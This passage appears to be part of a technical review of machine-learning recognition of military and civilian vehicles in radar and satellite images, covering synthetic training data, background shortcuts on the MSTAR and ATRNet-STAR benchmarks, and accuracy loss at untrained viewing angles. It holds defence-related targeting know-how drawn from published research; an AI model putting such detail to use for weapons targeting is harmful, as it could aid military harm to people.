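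More recent results are similar. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where Are We with Calibration under Dataset Shift in Image Classification?*, compared corrections on eight tasks. Those that also used a few images unrelated to the task worked best on changed images. Methods designed for shift weren't necessarily better than simple ones, and improving calibration on changed images often made it worse on familiar ones. Averaging several networks still helped. The tasks didn't involve missiles, so this is only indirect evidence about a case like Simpson's.

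Recalibration would help most if the Air Force had some labelled images from the second sensor. Temperature scaling adjusts only one number, so it needs far fewer images than retraining. Analysts who saw confidence scores near 25% would have had reason not to rely on the answers. But temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the classes, so the program would have made the same mistakes.

Another approach, out-of-distribution detection, tries to flag images unlike the training data. The simplest version flags images on which the model has low confidence, and would probably have missed most of the errors in Simpson's test. A better version compares the features the network computes for a new image with those of its training images, and might well flag a near-vertical view. The system could then withhold its answer but not correct it. If it flagged everything from the second sensor, the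 analysts would avoid false reports but have no automatic recognition for that sensor's images.

### Rendered pictures of military vehicles

To recognise missiles from above, a program needs training images that show them from above. Developers of driverless cars can photograph more streets, but few people can photograph Chinese or Russian missiles from every angle. Defense One's reporter, not Simpson, raised the possibility of using synthetic images.

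An experiment with camera images suggests that synthetic images help most when real ones are very scarce. In *Generating Synthetic Image Data with Blender to Address Data Scarcity* (2026), Berndt, Christensen and Jochumsen placed ten 3D models of military vehicles in computer-generated landscapes, varying the lighting, turret positions and camera distances. They trained detectors on up to 420 real images, with or without 420 rendered ones, and tested them on 320 other real images. They scored the detectors by F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$ and is low if either is low.

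| Real training images | F1, real images only | F1, with 420 rendered images |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 32% | 57% |
| 42 | 35% | 53% |
| 105 | 70% | 80% |
| 210 | 64% | 69% |
| 420 | 76% | 65% |

Adding the rendered images doubled recall from about 20% to 41% when there were 21 real images, but reduced it from 64% to 48% when all 420 were used. Berndt and colleagues conclude that synthetic images start to do harm as real ones become plentiful. They may be right, but they trained only one model for each entry, and the scores are erratic. Going from 105 to 210 real images lowered F1 in both columns, which suggests that chance affected the scores considerably.

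The rendered images didn't reliably improve the match between confidence and precision. With 105 real images, adding rendered ones lowered precision from 95% to 88% but raised average confidence slightly. With 420 real images, adding rendered ones raised precision from 93% to 97% but lowered average confidence slightly.

Synthetic images also have to cover the conditions in which the model will operate. Berndt and colleagues set bounds on the camera's elevation in advance, and give low to moderate angles as an example. A developer who used those bounds would have no near-vertical views. These views are easy to render, but the developer has to foresee that the model will need them.

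### The SAMPLE experiments

Radar has a longer history of such work because simulating radar images is cheaper than flying a radar to collect them. The best-known public test is SAMPLE, which the US Air Force Research Laboratory released in 2019. It pairs measured radar images of vehicles with simulated images of the same vehicles from the same angles. Many of the measured images come from MSTAR, a collection of airborne radar images of military vehicles that was over 20 years old by then.

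The simulation computes how radar pulses bounce off a 3D model. According to *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset*, the dataset's makers used photographs and notes from the original flights to put hatches, doors and equipment in the same positions on the models. The radar's wavelength is about 3 centimetres, so they had to check details of that size. They wanted to remove avoidable differences between the simulated and measured images and leave those that come from the simulation itself, such as its flat ground with uniform roughness and no rocks or plants.

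The public version has 806 pairs for training and 539 for testing, in ten vehicle classes. The training images have depression angles of 14 to 16 degrees, and the test images 17 degrees. In the hardest version of the task, a model is trained only on simulated images and tested on measured ones. A network trained on measured images almost always classified other measured images from a similar angle correctly, but one trained on simulated images did far worse.

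In *Bridging a Gap in SAR-ATR*, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021) tried to close this gap by changing how the network learns. A standard network got 64% of the measured images right. Adding random noise to the images, randomly switching off parts of the network during training, and using slightly softened labels raised this to 91%. Averaging several networks brought the best combinations to almost 95%.

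These scores depended heavily on how closely the two sets of images matched. Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022), in *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models*, point out that SAMPLE's makers shifted each measured image to line up its vehicle with the simulated one. Doing this in the field would require knowing which vehicle it was. SAMPLE also covers only compass angles from 10 to 80 degrees, which leaves out views from directly ahead, behind or the side.

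Camus and colleagues therefore made their own simulated images from 3D models they found on the internet. The model of the ZIL-131 truck was 40 centimetres too long and lacked a front winch, and the model of the T-62 tank had the wrong turret shape. They tested on MSTAR images taken from all around the vehicles, without lining them up. The method that had scored 91% on SAMPLE scored 20%, compared with about 10% for guessing. Training had appeared to go well, so developers without measured images would have had no warning of the low score.

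Part of the problem was the vehicle's position in the picture. Randomly shifting the training images by up to five pixels raised the same method's score to 31%, and raised a standard network without the additions from 24% to 43%. The researchers' own method reached 75%. It also varies the resolution, noise and ground brightness, and makes small changes to each image designed to mislead the network during training.

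They also made SAMPLE slightly harder by undoing the alignment and adding other versions of the T-72 tank and the BMP-2 infantry vehicle. Methods that had scored almost 95% dropped to 66%. This comparison is more convincing because the training images came from the same careful simulation as before. It suggests that much of the earlier success depended on simulating the exact vehicles in the test. Analysts will rarely know an adversary's missile launcher well enough to simulate it that closely, including details such as the position of its hatches.

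### How much of the gap remains

Simulated radar images have improved since then. Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025), in *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, used the same 3D models in two simulators. MOCEM searches for shapes that return strong echoes, such as metal corners, while Salsa traces individual rays as they bounce. Recognition models trained on MOCEM images got 80.6% of the measured MSTAR images right, those trained on Salsa images 86.4%, and those trained on both 87.9%.

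In 2022 Camus and colleagues argued that the low scores came from the learning methods, not from inaccurate simulation, because their own method did much better with the same images. The gap of almost six points between the two simulators shows that the simulation also matters.

The 87.9% accuracy also hides large differences between vehicles. The model correctly identified 99% of the D7 bulldozer images but only 76% of the T-72 images. It mistook a fifth of the T-72 images for the similar T-62. Counting both as main battle tanks raises overall accuracy to 92%, so simulation may already be good enough for users who don't need the exact type.

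The ground under the vehicle accounts for some of the earlier errors. Radar waves bounce between a vehicle and the ground before they return, so soil and roughness change the vehicle's own pattern of bright spots. Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, simulated the same vehicles on different surfaces. Accuracy on measured images was 78% without these bounces, 79% with perfectly flat ground, and 82% to 86% with rough ground. Cropping out the background can't remove its effect on the vehicle's echoes, though SAMPLE's makers had hoped that ignoring the background would help.

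Nobody knows in advance what ground an enemy vehicle will stand on, so Camus and colleagues trained on nine rough surfaces at once and reached 87% accuracy. On simulated test images, models trained on a single surface lost almost four percentage points on average when the surface changed. The extra images are quick to produce, since a single graphics card made the basic set of 21,600 in about seven minutes.

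Scalian, the French company that develops both simulators, carried out this work with French defence funding. Camus and colleagues say a blind test on other vehicles and another radar gave similar results, but they don't publish its scores. The MSTAR results also come from a fairly favourable setting, because the team set the simulators to imitate the MSTAR radar and trained at depression angles of 16 to 18 degrees for a test at 15. Simpson's case was much harder because the sensor and the angle both changed in ways the training data didn't cover.

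The remaining gap to the near-perfect scores of models trained on measured images is about 12 points. The real gap may be smaller, because those near-perfect scores are doubtful. Camus and colleagues noted in 2022 that the vehicles in MSTAR stand in the same places in the training and test images, so a model can learn to recognise the ground around a vehicle instead of the vehicle.

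## Radar models that recognise the background instead of the vehicle

A model uses a background shortcut when it identifies a vehicle from the ground around it. Camus and colleagues distrusted the near-perfect scores on MSTAR for this reason, and other researchers have been documenting the problem since 2004.

### The MSTAR benchmark

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and the Air Force Research Laboratory released the MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition) collection in the 1990s. It shows ten military vehicles from the air at a resolution of 0.3 metres: two tanks, four lighter armoured vehicles, a self-propelled gun, an anti-aircraft gun, a truck and a bulldozer. In the usual test, called standard operating conditions, a model trains on images taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees and classifies images taken at 15 degrees. *How Much of SAR Vehicle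 Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) used a public release with 3,671 training and 3,203 test images.

Deep networks classify about 99% of the MSTAR test images correctly, making only about 30 errors. This looked like success because guessing would get 10% right, some of the vehicles closely resemble each other, and no test image is in the training set. MSTAR became the field's main benchmark, and Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *ATRNet-STAR* that more than half of studies on radar target recognition still rely on it.

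However, the two-degree change leaves most other conditions the same. Liu and colleagues note that most of the public images come from a single location. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* that the vehicles all stand on flat grassland, but that the height, density and moisture of the grass affect its radar echoes. If the grass differed from one vehicle's spot to the next, a model could use it to identify the vehicle type. The collection details that might explain such differences aren't public.

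### Warnings since 2004

In 2004 Schumacher and Rosenbach compared results on MSTAR with results on images from the British company QinetiQ, which had stronger clutter (echoes from anything other than the target) and vehicles away from the centre. Schumacher and Schiller published a second paper in 2005. According to Shaya, both papers showed that several recognition methods scored high on MSTAR by relying on clutter that was identical in the training and test images, and both warned against extrapolating the scores to real conditions. These methods predate modern deep learning, so the problem lies in the data rather than in one type of model.

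Later teams found that neural networks also relied on the background. Belloni, Balleri and colleagues (2017), in *SAR image dataset of military ground targets with multiple poses for ATR*, noted that some methods classified MSTAR images well even when the vehicles were hidden. In 2018 F. Zhou and three co-authors trained a network on clutter (the radar background) alone and, as Shaya reports, it classified over 40% correctly. The same year Heiligers and Huizing mapped which pixels most influenced a network with 97.6% accuracy. For six of the ten vehicles, those pixels lay in the clutter.

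Belloni, Aouf and colleagues (2021), in *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, trained a network on whole MSTAR images. They then divided the test images into the vehicle, its radar shadow (the dark strip behind it that the pulses can't reach) and the background clutter, and blacked out some of these parts. The table gives the network's accuracy overall and on one vehicle, the BTR-70 armoured personnel carrier.

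| Visible parts of the image | All ten vehicles | BTR-70 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 98% | 100% |
| Everything except the vehicle | 27% | 29% |
| Everything except the clutter | 33% | 5% |
| Vehicle only | 34% | 6% |
| Clutter only | 23% | 70% |

Hiding the background clutter hurt recognition almost as much as hiding the vehicle. The network recognised the BTR-70 far more often from the surrounding grass than from the vehicle itself, which the overall accuracy of 98% does not show.

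These figures call for some caution because the network was not trained on blacked-out images. Hiding only the shadow reduced accuracy to 65%, even though accuracy from the shadow alone was only 16%, so the black patches probably caused some errors. The ZIL truck's score of 97% from clutter alone may also mean little, because the network may default to "ZIL" when its confidence is low. Belloni and colleagues also point out that some echoes that bounce between the vehicle and the ground may appear in the clutter pixels.

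### How much each region contributes

Li and colleagues divided the credit for correct answers among the vehicle $T$, its shadow $S$ and the clutter $C$. They used the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its members. Let $v$ be the network's raw score for the right class when only the listed regions are visible and faint random noise fills the rest. The clutter's share is the average amount that it adds to the score, over every order in which the three regions could appear:

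$$\phi_C = \tfrac{1}{3}\left[v(C)-v(\varnothing)\right] + \tfrac{1}{6}\left[v(CT)-v(T)\right] + \tfrac{1}{6}\left[v(CS)-v(S)\right] + \tfrac{1}{3}\left[v(CTS)-v(TS)\right]$$

Suppose the whole image scores 12 and pure noise scores 0. If the clutter adds 3 points to the noise, 4 to the vehicle, 2 to the shadow and 6 to the vehicle and shadow together, its Shapley value is 1 + 0.67 + 0.33 + 2 = 4, or a third of the whole image's score.

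Across eight networks, the clutter's share ranged from 27% to 50%, and in four of them it was larger than the vehicle's share. Choosing the network with the best test accuracy, 98.2%, would have meant choosing the one that relied most on the clutter, which was MSTAR's grass. The clutter accounted for half of that network's score and the vehicle for 27%.

Li and colleagues traced part of this to the signal-to-clutter ratio, which compares the average brightness of the vehicle with that of the ground:

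$$\text{SCR} = 20 \log_{10}\frac{\text{mean brightness of vehicle}}{\text{mean brightness of clutter}}$$

A vehicle four times as bright as the ground has a vehicle-to-ground brightness ratio of 12 decibels. In MSTAR, the typical ratio differs between vehicle types but is similar in each type's training and test images, so a network can use it to tell the types apart. When the researchers rescaled the background clutter to remove these differences, the clutter's relative contribution to the networks' classifications fell. The larger networks still relied on the clutter considerably, apparently because of its texture, which rescaling doesn't change.

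### A newer benchmark with five scenes

China's National University of Defense Technology spent nearly two years building the ATRNet-STAR dataset to replace MSTAR. A drone-mounted radar imaged 40 types of civilian vehicle, from mini cars to special-purpose trucks, in a city, a factory, woodland, sandstone terrain and bare soil. The radar operated at depression angles of 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees and in two bands, X at 9.6 gigahertz and Ku at 14.6. Liu and colleagues report 194,324 images, but Shaya found that this total counts each image twice, once in each of two coordinate systems, and used about 97,000.

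The basic test divides the images at random, so all five scenes appear in both training and testing. In the scene-change test, models train on the two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and classify vehicles in the other three. Liu and colleagues ran ten classification methods on both tests. The table shows four of them: ConvNeXt, a general image network pretrained on photographs; SARATR-X, a foundation model trained on radar images; and two methods the university's researchers designed for radar.

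| Method | Random split | New scenes | Woodland only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARATR-X | 96.4% | 19.5% | 2.7% |
| ConvNeXt | 96.0% | 16.5% | 4.2% |
| HDANet | 89.1% | 33.6% | 27.6% |
| LDSF | 88.2% | 29.7% | 26.3% |

All ten methods scored between 12.9% and 33.6% in the new scenes. A developer choosing a model by its random-split score would pick SARATR-X, which scored 19.5% in the new scenes, well below HDANet. Detectors, which had to find each vehicle as well as name it, reached a mean average precision of only 20% to 37%.

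A smaller training set explains little of the drop. The scene-change test has 19,584 training images, compared with 68,091 in the random split. But ConvNeXt still got 81.6% right in another test that used only 18,071 training images, taken from all the scenes, and added MSTAR's ten vehicles to the 40.

The new scenes also change how the vehicles look. Buildings and trees can hide part of a vehicle, and echoes from tall objects nearby can overlap it in the image. Liu and colleagues blamed interference from the background, but their test couldn't separate changes in the vehicle's own echoes from a model's reliance on the surrounding ground.

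Changing the radar band lowered scores much less. Models trained on X-band images scored up to 89% on Ku-band ones. But the training and test images showed the same scenes, so a model could still use the ground as a cue if the ground looks similar in both bands. The result may therefore understate how much accuracy would drop with a new sensor in a new place.

### Hiding the vehicle

Shaya measured the background's role more directly. The experiment starts with a square centred on each vehicle and makes four versions of every image:

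- the whole image
- the background only, with everything inside the square blacked out
- the vehicle only, with everything outside the square blacked out
- a map showing which pixels the square covers, with no radar data at all

The last version tests whether a network can identify a vehicle's type from its position in the image. The square is the same size for every vehicle in a given test, so it can't reveal the vehicle's length. Shaya trained a separate ConvNeXt network on each version and tested it on images with the same masking, repeating each run three times from different random starting points. These networks were therefore trained on images with black patches, unlike the one that Belloni and colleagues tested.

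| Test | Whole image | Background only | Vehicle only | Position only | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | – | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, random split | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 5.2% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 5.2% | 2.5% |

The background-only MSTAR images were 128 pixels wide, with a black 96-pixel square in the middle, leaving a 16-pixel frame of ground. The network still classified 73.3% of them correctly. Shrinking the square to 64 pixels raised accuracy only to 74.9%, so most of the information can't come from echoes right beside the vehicle. A small network not pretrained on photographs scored 61.8% with the 16-pixel frame, so the shortcut isn't limited to large networks.

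The 73.3% is the score of a network trained only on the ground, so it doesn't mean that the ground produces three quarters of the correct answers on whole images. The vehicle alone is enough for 98.5%, so a network that sees the whole image could in principle ignore the ground.

Results in the new scenes suggest that the network relied on the background, because removing it raised accuracy from 22.8% to 30.8%, with gains in the city, the factory and the woodland. The network that saw only the background got 75.6% right on images held back from the training scenes but 6.9% in the new ones, barely above the 5.2% for position alone.

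The shortcut seems to account for only part of the failure. With whole images, accuracy fell 74 points, from 96.8% in the training scenes to 22.8% in the new ones. With the vehicle only, it still fell 64 points, from 94.7% to 30.8%. The "vehicle only" images contain some ground, because the square is 80 pixels wide and the median box around a vehicle, at 45 by 45 pixels, covers only about a third of it. A tighter crop might recover more accuracy, but it couldn't reveal parts of a vehicle that a building hides.

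The study is a single-author preprint, and its main results come from one network trained in one way. Masking also changes the input, since real radar images contain no large black squares. Using the same masks in training and testing reduces this problem but may not remove it.

The square may also leave some of a vehicle's shadow visible. At a depression angle of 15 degrees, a truck 3 metres tall casts a shadow about 11 metres long, while the square on the ATRNet-STAR images reaches about 5 or 6 metres from the vehicle's centre. Part of the 63.3% may therefore come from shadows, which carry information about the vehicle. Shadows probably didn't contribute most of it, because the background-only score almost vanished in the new scenes. However, buildings and trees also obscure shadows in those scenes, which may explain some of the drop.

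Other evidence supports the main findings. The background-only score on MSTAR agrees with almost two decades of earlier work, and the 22.8% is within the range that Liu and colleagues report for their ten methods. The code is public, so other researchers can check the other results.

### Why the ground helps and then hurts

In ATRNet-STAR, a network can identify a vehicle from the ground around it, even though all 40 types appear in several of the scenes. Liu and colleagues moved the vehicles only occasionally because of the time and cost, so many images of a vehicle show it on the same spot from slightly different directions. A random split puts some of these near-copies in the training set and others in the test set. A network that learns what the ground at that spot looks like will often get the test image right.

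Suppose a network has to choose between a pickup and a van, and the vehicle's echoes give the pickup a lead of 1.5 points in the raw scores. In a familiar scene, the pickup stands on gravel that no van stood on in the training images. This adds 2 points, and the lead of 3.5 gives the pickup a probability of 97%. In a new scene, the ground under the pickup resembles the ground under the vans in the training images, which takes away 2 points. The van now leads by 0.5, and the network wrongly answers "van" with a probability of 62%. With the background removed, the pickup would lead by 1.5 in both scenes, and the network would give it a probability of 82%.

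In familiar scenes, the ground usually raises the score of the correct class. In new scenes it still raises the score of some class, but with 40 classes that is rarely the correct one, and the network cannot detect that the cue has stopped working.

A network that relies on the background can also learn less about the vehicles. If the ground already gives the right class a probability of 95%, the training penalty is only 0.05, and learning the shape of the cab or the position of the wheels can reduce it only slightly. Cropping the background out of only the test images wouldn't fix this, because the network would never have learned those details. Shaya removed it from the training images as well.

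### A foundation model trained on radar

Shaya repeated the four-version experiment with SARATR-X, a model that had already learned from about 180,000 radar images. It learned by masked image modelling, in which a program hides patches of an image and the model learns to fill them in. Learning from so many radar images might have taught it to concentrate on vehicles.

SARATR-X did better than ConvNeXt when only the background was visible. It scored 79.2% on MSTAR, against ConvNeXt's 73.3%, and 67.5% on the random split of ATRNet-STAR, against 63.3%. On whole images the two were almost equal, so the usual accuracy score would not have revealed that SARATR-X extracts more information from the background.

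Shaya concludes that SARATR-X relies on the background more than ConvNeXt does. But the experiment shows only that SARATR-X can make better use of the background when it has nothing else, not that it relies on it more when the vehicle is also visible. The scene-change test comes closer to measuring reliance. Removing the background there raised SARATR-X from 16.8% to 26.1%, a gain of 9.3 points, compared with 8.0 for ConvNeXt. With three runs each, that difference is too small to show which model relies on the background more, but it's clear that training on radar images didn't stop SARATR-X from relying on it.

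Masked image modelling may cause this reliance on the background. Most of a radar image is terrain, so a model that learns to fill in missing patches gets good at representing terrain texture. Shaya suggests this explanation but doesn't test it. The comparison also covers only one radar foundation model, and the images had to be enlarged to fit its input.

Neither ConvNeXt nor SARATR-X is clearly better in new scenes. ConvNeXt was 6 points ahead in Shaya's runs, but Liu and colleagues found SARATR-X ahead by 3, so the ranking seems to depend on training details.

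### Attempts to remove the shortcut

The simplest remedy is to train on vehicles without their surroundings. Heiligers and Huizing removed the background from the MSTAR images in 2018 and, as Shaya reports, still classified 97.2% of the vehicles correctly. The background contributed little to that score, so a network can tell these vehicles apart by their own echoes when the viewing angle hardly changes. The result also suggests that recognising the background does not explain most of the gap between 97.2% and the 88% scored by Camus and colleagues' models, which trained on simulated images.

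Cutting out a vehicle requires knowing where it is. Shaya used boxes drawn by the dataset's labellers, even on the test images, but a fielded system would have to find each vehicle first. In *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer*, Dong, Han and colleagues (2023) add that the irregular shapes and varied sizes of uncooperative targets make it hard to remove the background cleanly.

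Other methods keep the background but try to stop the network from using it. Geng and colleagues put other clutter behind the vehicles during training. Shaya reports that they found accuracy falls to between 50% and 60% when the clutter in the test images changes. Peng and colleagues train a network to produce similar internal features for a vehicle whatever clutter surrounds it. Dong and colleagues add a term to the training penalty meant to reduce the background's influence on those features.

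Shaya notes that the studies behind these methods all used MSTAR, which makes them weak evidence of how the methods would perform in new scenes. MSTAR's backgrounds are all grassland, so swapping them mostly replaces one patch of grass with another. Pasting a vehicle onto new ground also leaves the vehicle's radar echoes unchanged, but simulations by Camus and colleagues show that rough ground alters them.

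ATRNet-STAR's new scenes are a harder test. HDANet, which did best on them with 33.6%, learns to mark out the vehicle's pixels as well as name the vehicle. This helped most in woodland, where it scored 27.6% against ConvNeXt's 4.2%, but it lost about 7 points on the random split. LDSF, which reached 29.7% on the new scenes, also uses the phase of the radar wave, meaning the point in its cycle at which the wave returns. Phase seems to help separate vehicles from clutter, but it is sensitive to the sensor. When the band changed from X to Ku, LDSF scored 61% and ConvNeXt 88%.

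Shaya's standard network with a simple crop scored 30.8%, close to HDANet's result, with no change to the network's design. But even HDANet misidentifies two vehicles in three, and its developers say they haven't found a good way to handle changes of scene or viewing angle, which Shaya tested separately. Shaya proposes comparing how well three training methods work in new scenes: dimming the background in steps, pasting vehicles onto other backgrounds, and penalising a network for using pixels outside the vehicle's box. In the meantime, developers can check whether a network relies on the background by doing two extra training runs per test, one with only the background and one with only the vehicle.

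## Radar and satellite models at an untrained viewing angle

A model can fail to recognize a vehicle in a familiar place because the sensor views it from a new angle. Both the depression angle and the azimuth matter. The depression angle depends on the sensor's height and distance, so flight planners can choose it. The azimuth is the sensor's viewing direction relative to the way the vehicle points. The crew has little control over the azimuth because a vehicle may face any direction.

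### What the angle changes in a radar image

A radar places each echo in the image according to its distance from the sensor. The roof of a truck is closer to an aircraft than the ground directly beneath it, so its echo appears too near the sensor. Radar engineers call this displacement layover. For a point at height $h$ and a depression angle $\theta$, it is about $h\tan\theta$ along the ground. The truck's radar shadow has a length of $h/\tan\theta$. A truck 3 metres tall gives these values:

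| Depression angle | Layover of the roof | Length of the shadow |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 0.8 m | 11.2 m |
| 30° | 1.7 m | 5.2 m |
| 45° | 3.0 m | 3.0 m |
| 60° | 5.2 m | 1.7 m |

The brightest points also change with the viewing angle, because a flat metal plate returns a strong echo only when it faces the radar almost squarely. A plate that slopes 30 degrees from the horizontal can therefore be bright at a depression angle of 60 degrees and dull at 15. Liu and colleagues add that the shadow of a building or the layover of a tree may cover a vehicle from one angle but not from another.

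### Accuracy at angles left out of training

Shaya measured how a new depression angle affects recognition on ATRNet-STAR, the Chinese radar benchmark with 40 types of civilian vehicle. The benchmark has images at 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees. For each of the 14 combinations that leave out at least one angle, Shaya trained a ConvNeXt network three times and tested it at every angle left out. Each training set had 230 images of each vehicle type, divided equally among its angles, so a network trained on three angles had no more images than a network trained on one.

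The table gives the percent accuracy of networks trained at one angle. Where the training and test angles match, the score comes from images held back from training.

| Training angle | Test at 15° | Test at 30° | Test at 45° | Test at 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 88 | 55 | 41 | 22 |
| 30° | 59 | 88 | 71 | 30 |
| 45° | 47 | 72 | 89 | 42 |
| 60° | 30 | 39 | 50 | 83 |

Shaya reports a mean accuracy of 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Guessing would be 2.5% accurate. The 45-degree figure comes from only two combinations of angles.

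Accuracy varied widely around these means, from 37% to 72% at a gap of 15 degrees. Networks did well when they were trained at 30 degrees and tested at 45, or the reverse, but none exceeded 42% when tested at 60. Someone who relied on the 57% mean to plan a flight at 60 degrees would get about 39% accuracy.

Shaya suggests, but has not tested, that shadows, layover and the strongest reflecting points change fastest at steep angles. The geometry supports this for layover but not for shadows. Between 45 and 60 degrees, the layover of the 3-metre truck grows by 2.2 metres, compared with 0.9 metres between 15 and 30 degrees. Its shadow shrinks by 1.3 metres, compared with 6 metres over the lower range. If geometry explains the low scores at 60 degrees, layover and the strongest reflecting points probably matter more than shadow length.

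A new angle in a new place would probably lower accuracy further, because these networks could still use familiar ground as a cue.

### Why more training angles didn't help

When the nearest training angle was 15 degrees from the test angle, networks trained on one, two and three angles averaged 58%, 58% and 56% accuracy. Adding angles didn't help, largely because the total number of training images was fixed at about 230, which left about 115 per angle with two angles and 77 with three. For a test at 45 degrees, 230 images taken at 30 degrees gave 71.0%. Replacing half of them with images taken at 60 degrees gave 71.3%. Replacing half with images taken at 15 degrees gave only 63.9%, because those are twice as far from the test angle.

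Training at more angles still helps, mainly by making large gaps rarer, but this comparison doesn't show that benefit because it holds the gap constant. If a radar will take equal numbers of images at all four angles, the best single training angle is 45 degrees, which averages about 63% in the table, with a low of 42%. A network trained on the same number of images, taken at 15, 45 and 60 degrees, would average about 72%, and it scored 68% at the one angle missing from its training.

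A programme that flies at a new angle usually adds images instead of discarding old ones. The network trained at both 30 and 60 degrees had half as many 30-degree images as the network trained at 30 degrees alone, yet it performed as well, so the 60-degree images apparently made up for the missing ones. The two-angle network might well have done better with 230 images at each angle, but Shaya didn't test larger training sets.

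More images at the training angle seem less useful. Liu and colleagues trained ConvNeXt on more than 22,000 images at 15 degrees, about two and a half times Shaya's total. It scored 63% at 30 degrees, 45% at 45 degrees and 21% at 60 degrees, compared with 55%, 41% and 22% for Shaya's network. The training procedures differ, but the extra images apparently helped at 30 and 45 degrees and not at 60.

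### Vehicles missing from part of the library

A reference library is the collection of stored or training images of each vehicle at each angle. An army can image its own trucks from any direction, but it may have images of an adversary's new launcher from only one. Shaya simulated a library with such gaps by training networks on images from two angles and testing them at the second. Thirty vehicle types had 115 training images at each angle, while the other ten had 230 at the first angle and none at the second. Shaya did this with four different groups of ten, so that each vehicle type was missing from the second angle once.

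The table compares these networks with networks trained without images of any vehicle at the test angle. The last column is calculated from the two before it, giving each of the 40 vehicles equal weight.

| First angle → test angle | No vehicle has images at the test angle | The ten missing vehicles | The thirty covered vehicles | All 40 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° → 45° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 85.6% | 81.4% |
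| 15° → 45° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 81.1% | 68.0% |
| 15° → 60° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 68.6% | 53.7% |

In the last row, giving thirty vehicles images at 60 degrees raised the average over all 40 from 22.4% to 53.7%, but accuracy on the ten vehicles without them fell from 22.4% to 9.0%, and to 2.7% in one run. A developer who looked only at the average would miss this drop, even though the average weights every vehicle equally, because three quarters of the vehicles have the new images. If only two vehicles lacked them and each group's accuracy stayed the same, the average would be 65.6%.

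The missing vehicles had 230 images at the first angle in both experiments, so a shortage of images there can't explain the drop. Shaya attributes it to the network using the angle itself as a cue. During training, every 60-degree image showed one of the thirty covered vehicles. Giving the other ten low scores on those images therefore reduced the training penalty, and their scores stay low when one of them does appear at 60 degrees.

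The network's errors fit this explanation. It labeled 89.5% of the missing vehicles' images as covered vehicles, compared with the 75% expected from random guessing. It labeled 9.0% correctly and confused only the remaining 1.5% with another missing vehicle.

Reports about the covered vehicles also become less reliable. In a test with 100 images of each vehicle, the network would give a covered vehicle's name to 895 of the 1,000 images of missing vehicles. Even if it also gave a covered vehicle's name to all 3,000 images of covered vehicles, 895 of those 3,895 reports, or 23%, would be about a missing vehicle, and if it named fewer, the share would rise. The share would also be higher in a theatre where the missing vehicles are common, as an adversary's own vehicles would be.

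Shaya calls these errors confident, but the published results include only the names the network chose, without its confidence scores. A confidence threshold might catch some errors, but the Air Force missile test suggests that it wouldn't be reliable.

### Azimuth, radar band and polarisation

Liu and colleagues tested changes of azimuth, band and polarisation (the direction in which the radar wave oscillates) on the same benchmark. In the polarisation test, the radar sent and received horizontal waves for the training images, and the test images used the other three combinations of horizontal and vertical. The table compares ConvNeXt, the radar foundation model SARATR-X, ViT (a transformer network pretrained on photographs) and LDSF, which uses the phase of the radar wave.

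| Change between training and test | ConvNeXt | SARATR-X | ViT | LDSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random split) | 96.0% | 96.4% | 76.4% | 88.2% |
| Depression: 15° to 30°, 45° and 60° | 43.1% | 39.9% | 30.4% | 28.3% |
| Azimuth: 0–60° to all other directions | 21.1% | 26.4% | 29.0% | 22.5% |
| Band: X to Ku | 88.4% | 89.2% | 65.7% | 60.9% |
| Polarisation: horizontal to the others | 83.1% | 84.6% | 53.6% | 55.1% |

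ConvNeXt and SARATR-X performed well with a new radar band or polarisation. SARATR-X also scored 89.1% when the training and test bands were swapped. LDSF did much worse on both changes, as its reliance on phase would suggest. LDSF was also one of the best methods in new scenes, so a user who chose it for a new location could lose accuracy if the radar changed too.

All ten methods did poorly at new azimuths. ViT did best but was still wrong 71% of the time, although Liu and colleagues describe it as insensitive to azimuth. It was also the weakest of the ten on the random split, so a developer would probably have rejected it. ConvNeXt scored 37% on the 60 degrees just before its training range, 26% on the 60 degrees just after it, and between 11% and 20% elsewhere. Nine of the ten methods did better on views directly opposite the training range than on the views to either side of those, perhaps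 because a boxy vehicle has a similar outline from the front and the back.

The polarisation test is easier than a real change of radar. The equipment recorded all four polarisation combinations, and there are almost exactly three test images for each training image, so nearly every test image probably has a matching training image of the same vehicle on the same spot from the same direction. The good scores show that changing polarisation alone has a limited effect on accuracy, but another radar might also differ in resolution and noise.

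Detectors struggled with the angle too. After training at 15 degrees, their mean average precision at 60 degrees was between 4% and 10%.

### One city from 27 angles

Optical images change with viewing angle for partly different reasons than radar images do. The off-nadir angle is zero when the satellite looks straight down and grows as the view becomes more slanted. A vertical view shows only the roofs of buildings, while a slanted one also shows walls. As the angle grows, tall buildings hide more of what stands behind them, and each pixel covers more ground. The side facing the satellite may be in sunlight or in shade. Roofs also shift away from the sensor in the image, whereas radar layover shifts them towards it. For a building 10 metres tall, the shift is about 1.4 metres at 8 degrees off-nadir and at least 14 metres at 54 degrees.

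In *SpaceNet MVOI*, Weir, Lindenbaum and colleagues (2019) isolated the effect of viewing angle using images of Atlanta. A WorldView-2 satellite imaged the same 665 square kilometres 27 times within five minutes on 22 December 2009, at angles from 7.8 to 54 degrees, so the season, weather and position of the sun hardly changed. Experts outlined 126,747 buildings on the most vertical image, and the researchers used the same outlines for all 27. They split the area by location, so no building appeared in both training and testing.

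They scored models by F1 and counted a building as found if the model's outline overlapped the true one by more than 50%. The best model, TernausNet, gave these F1 scores:

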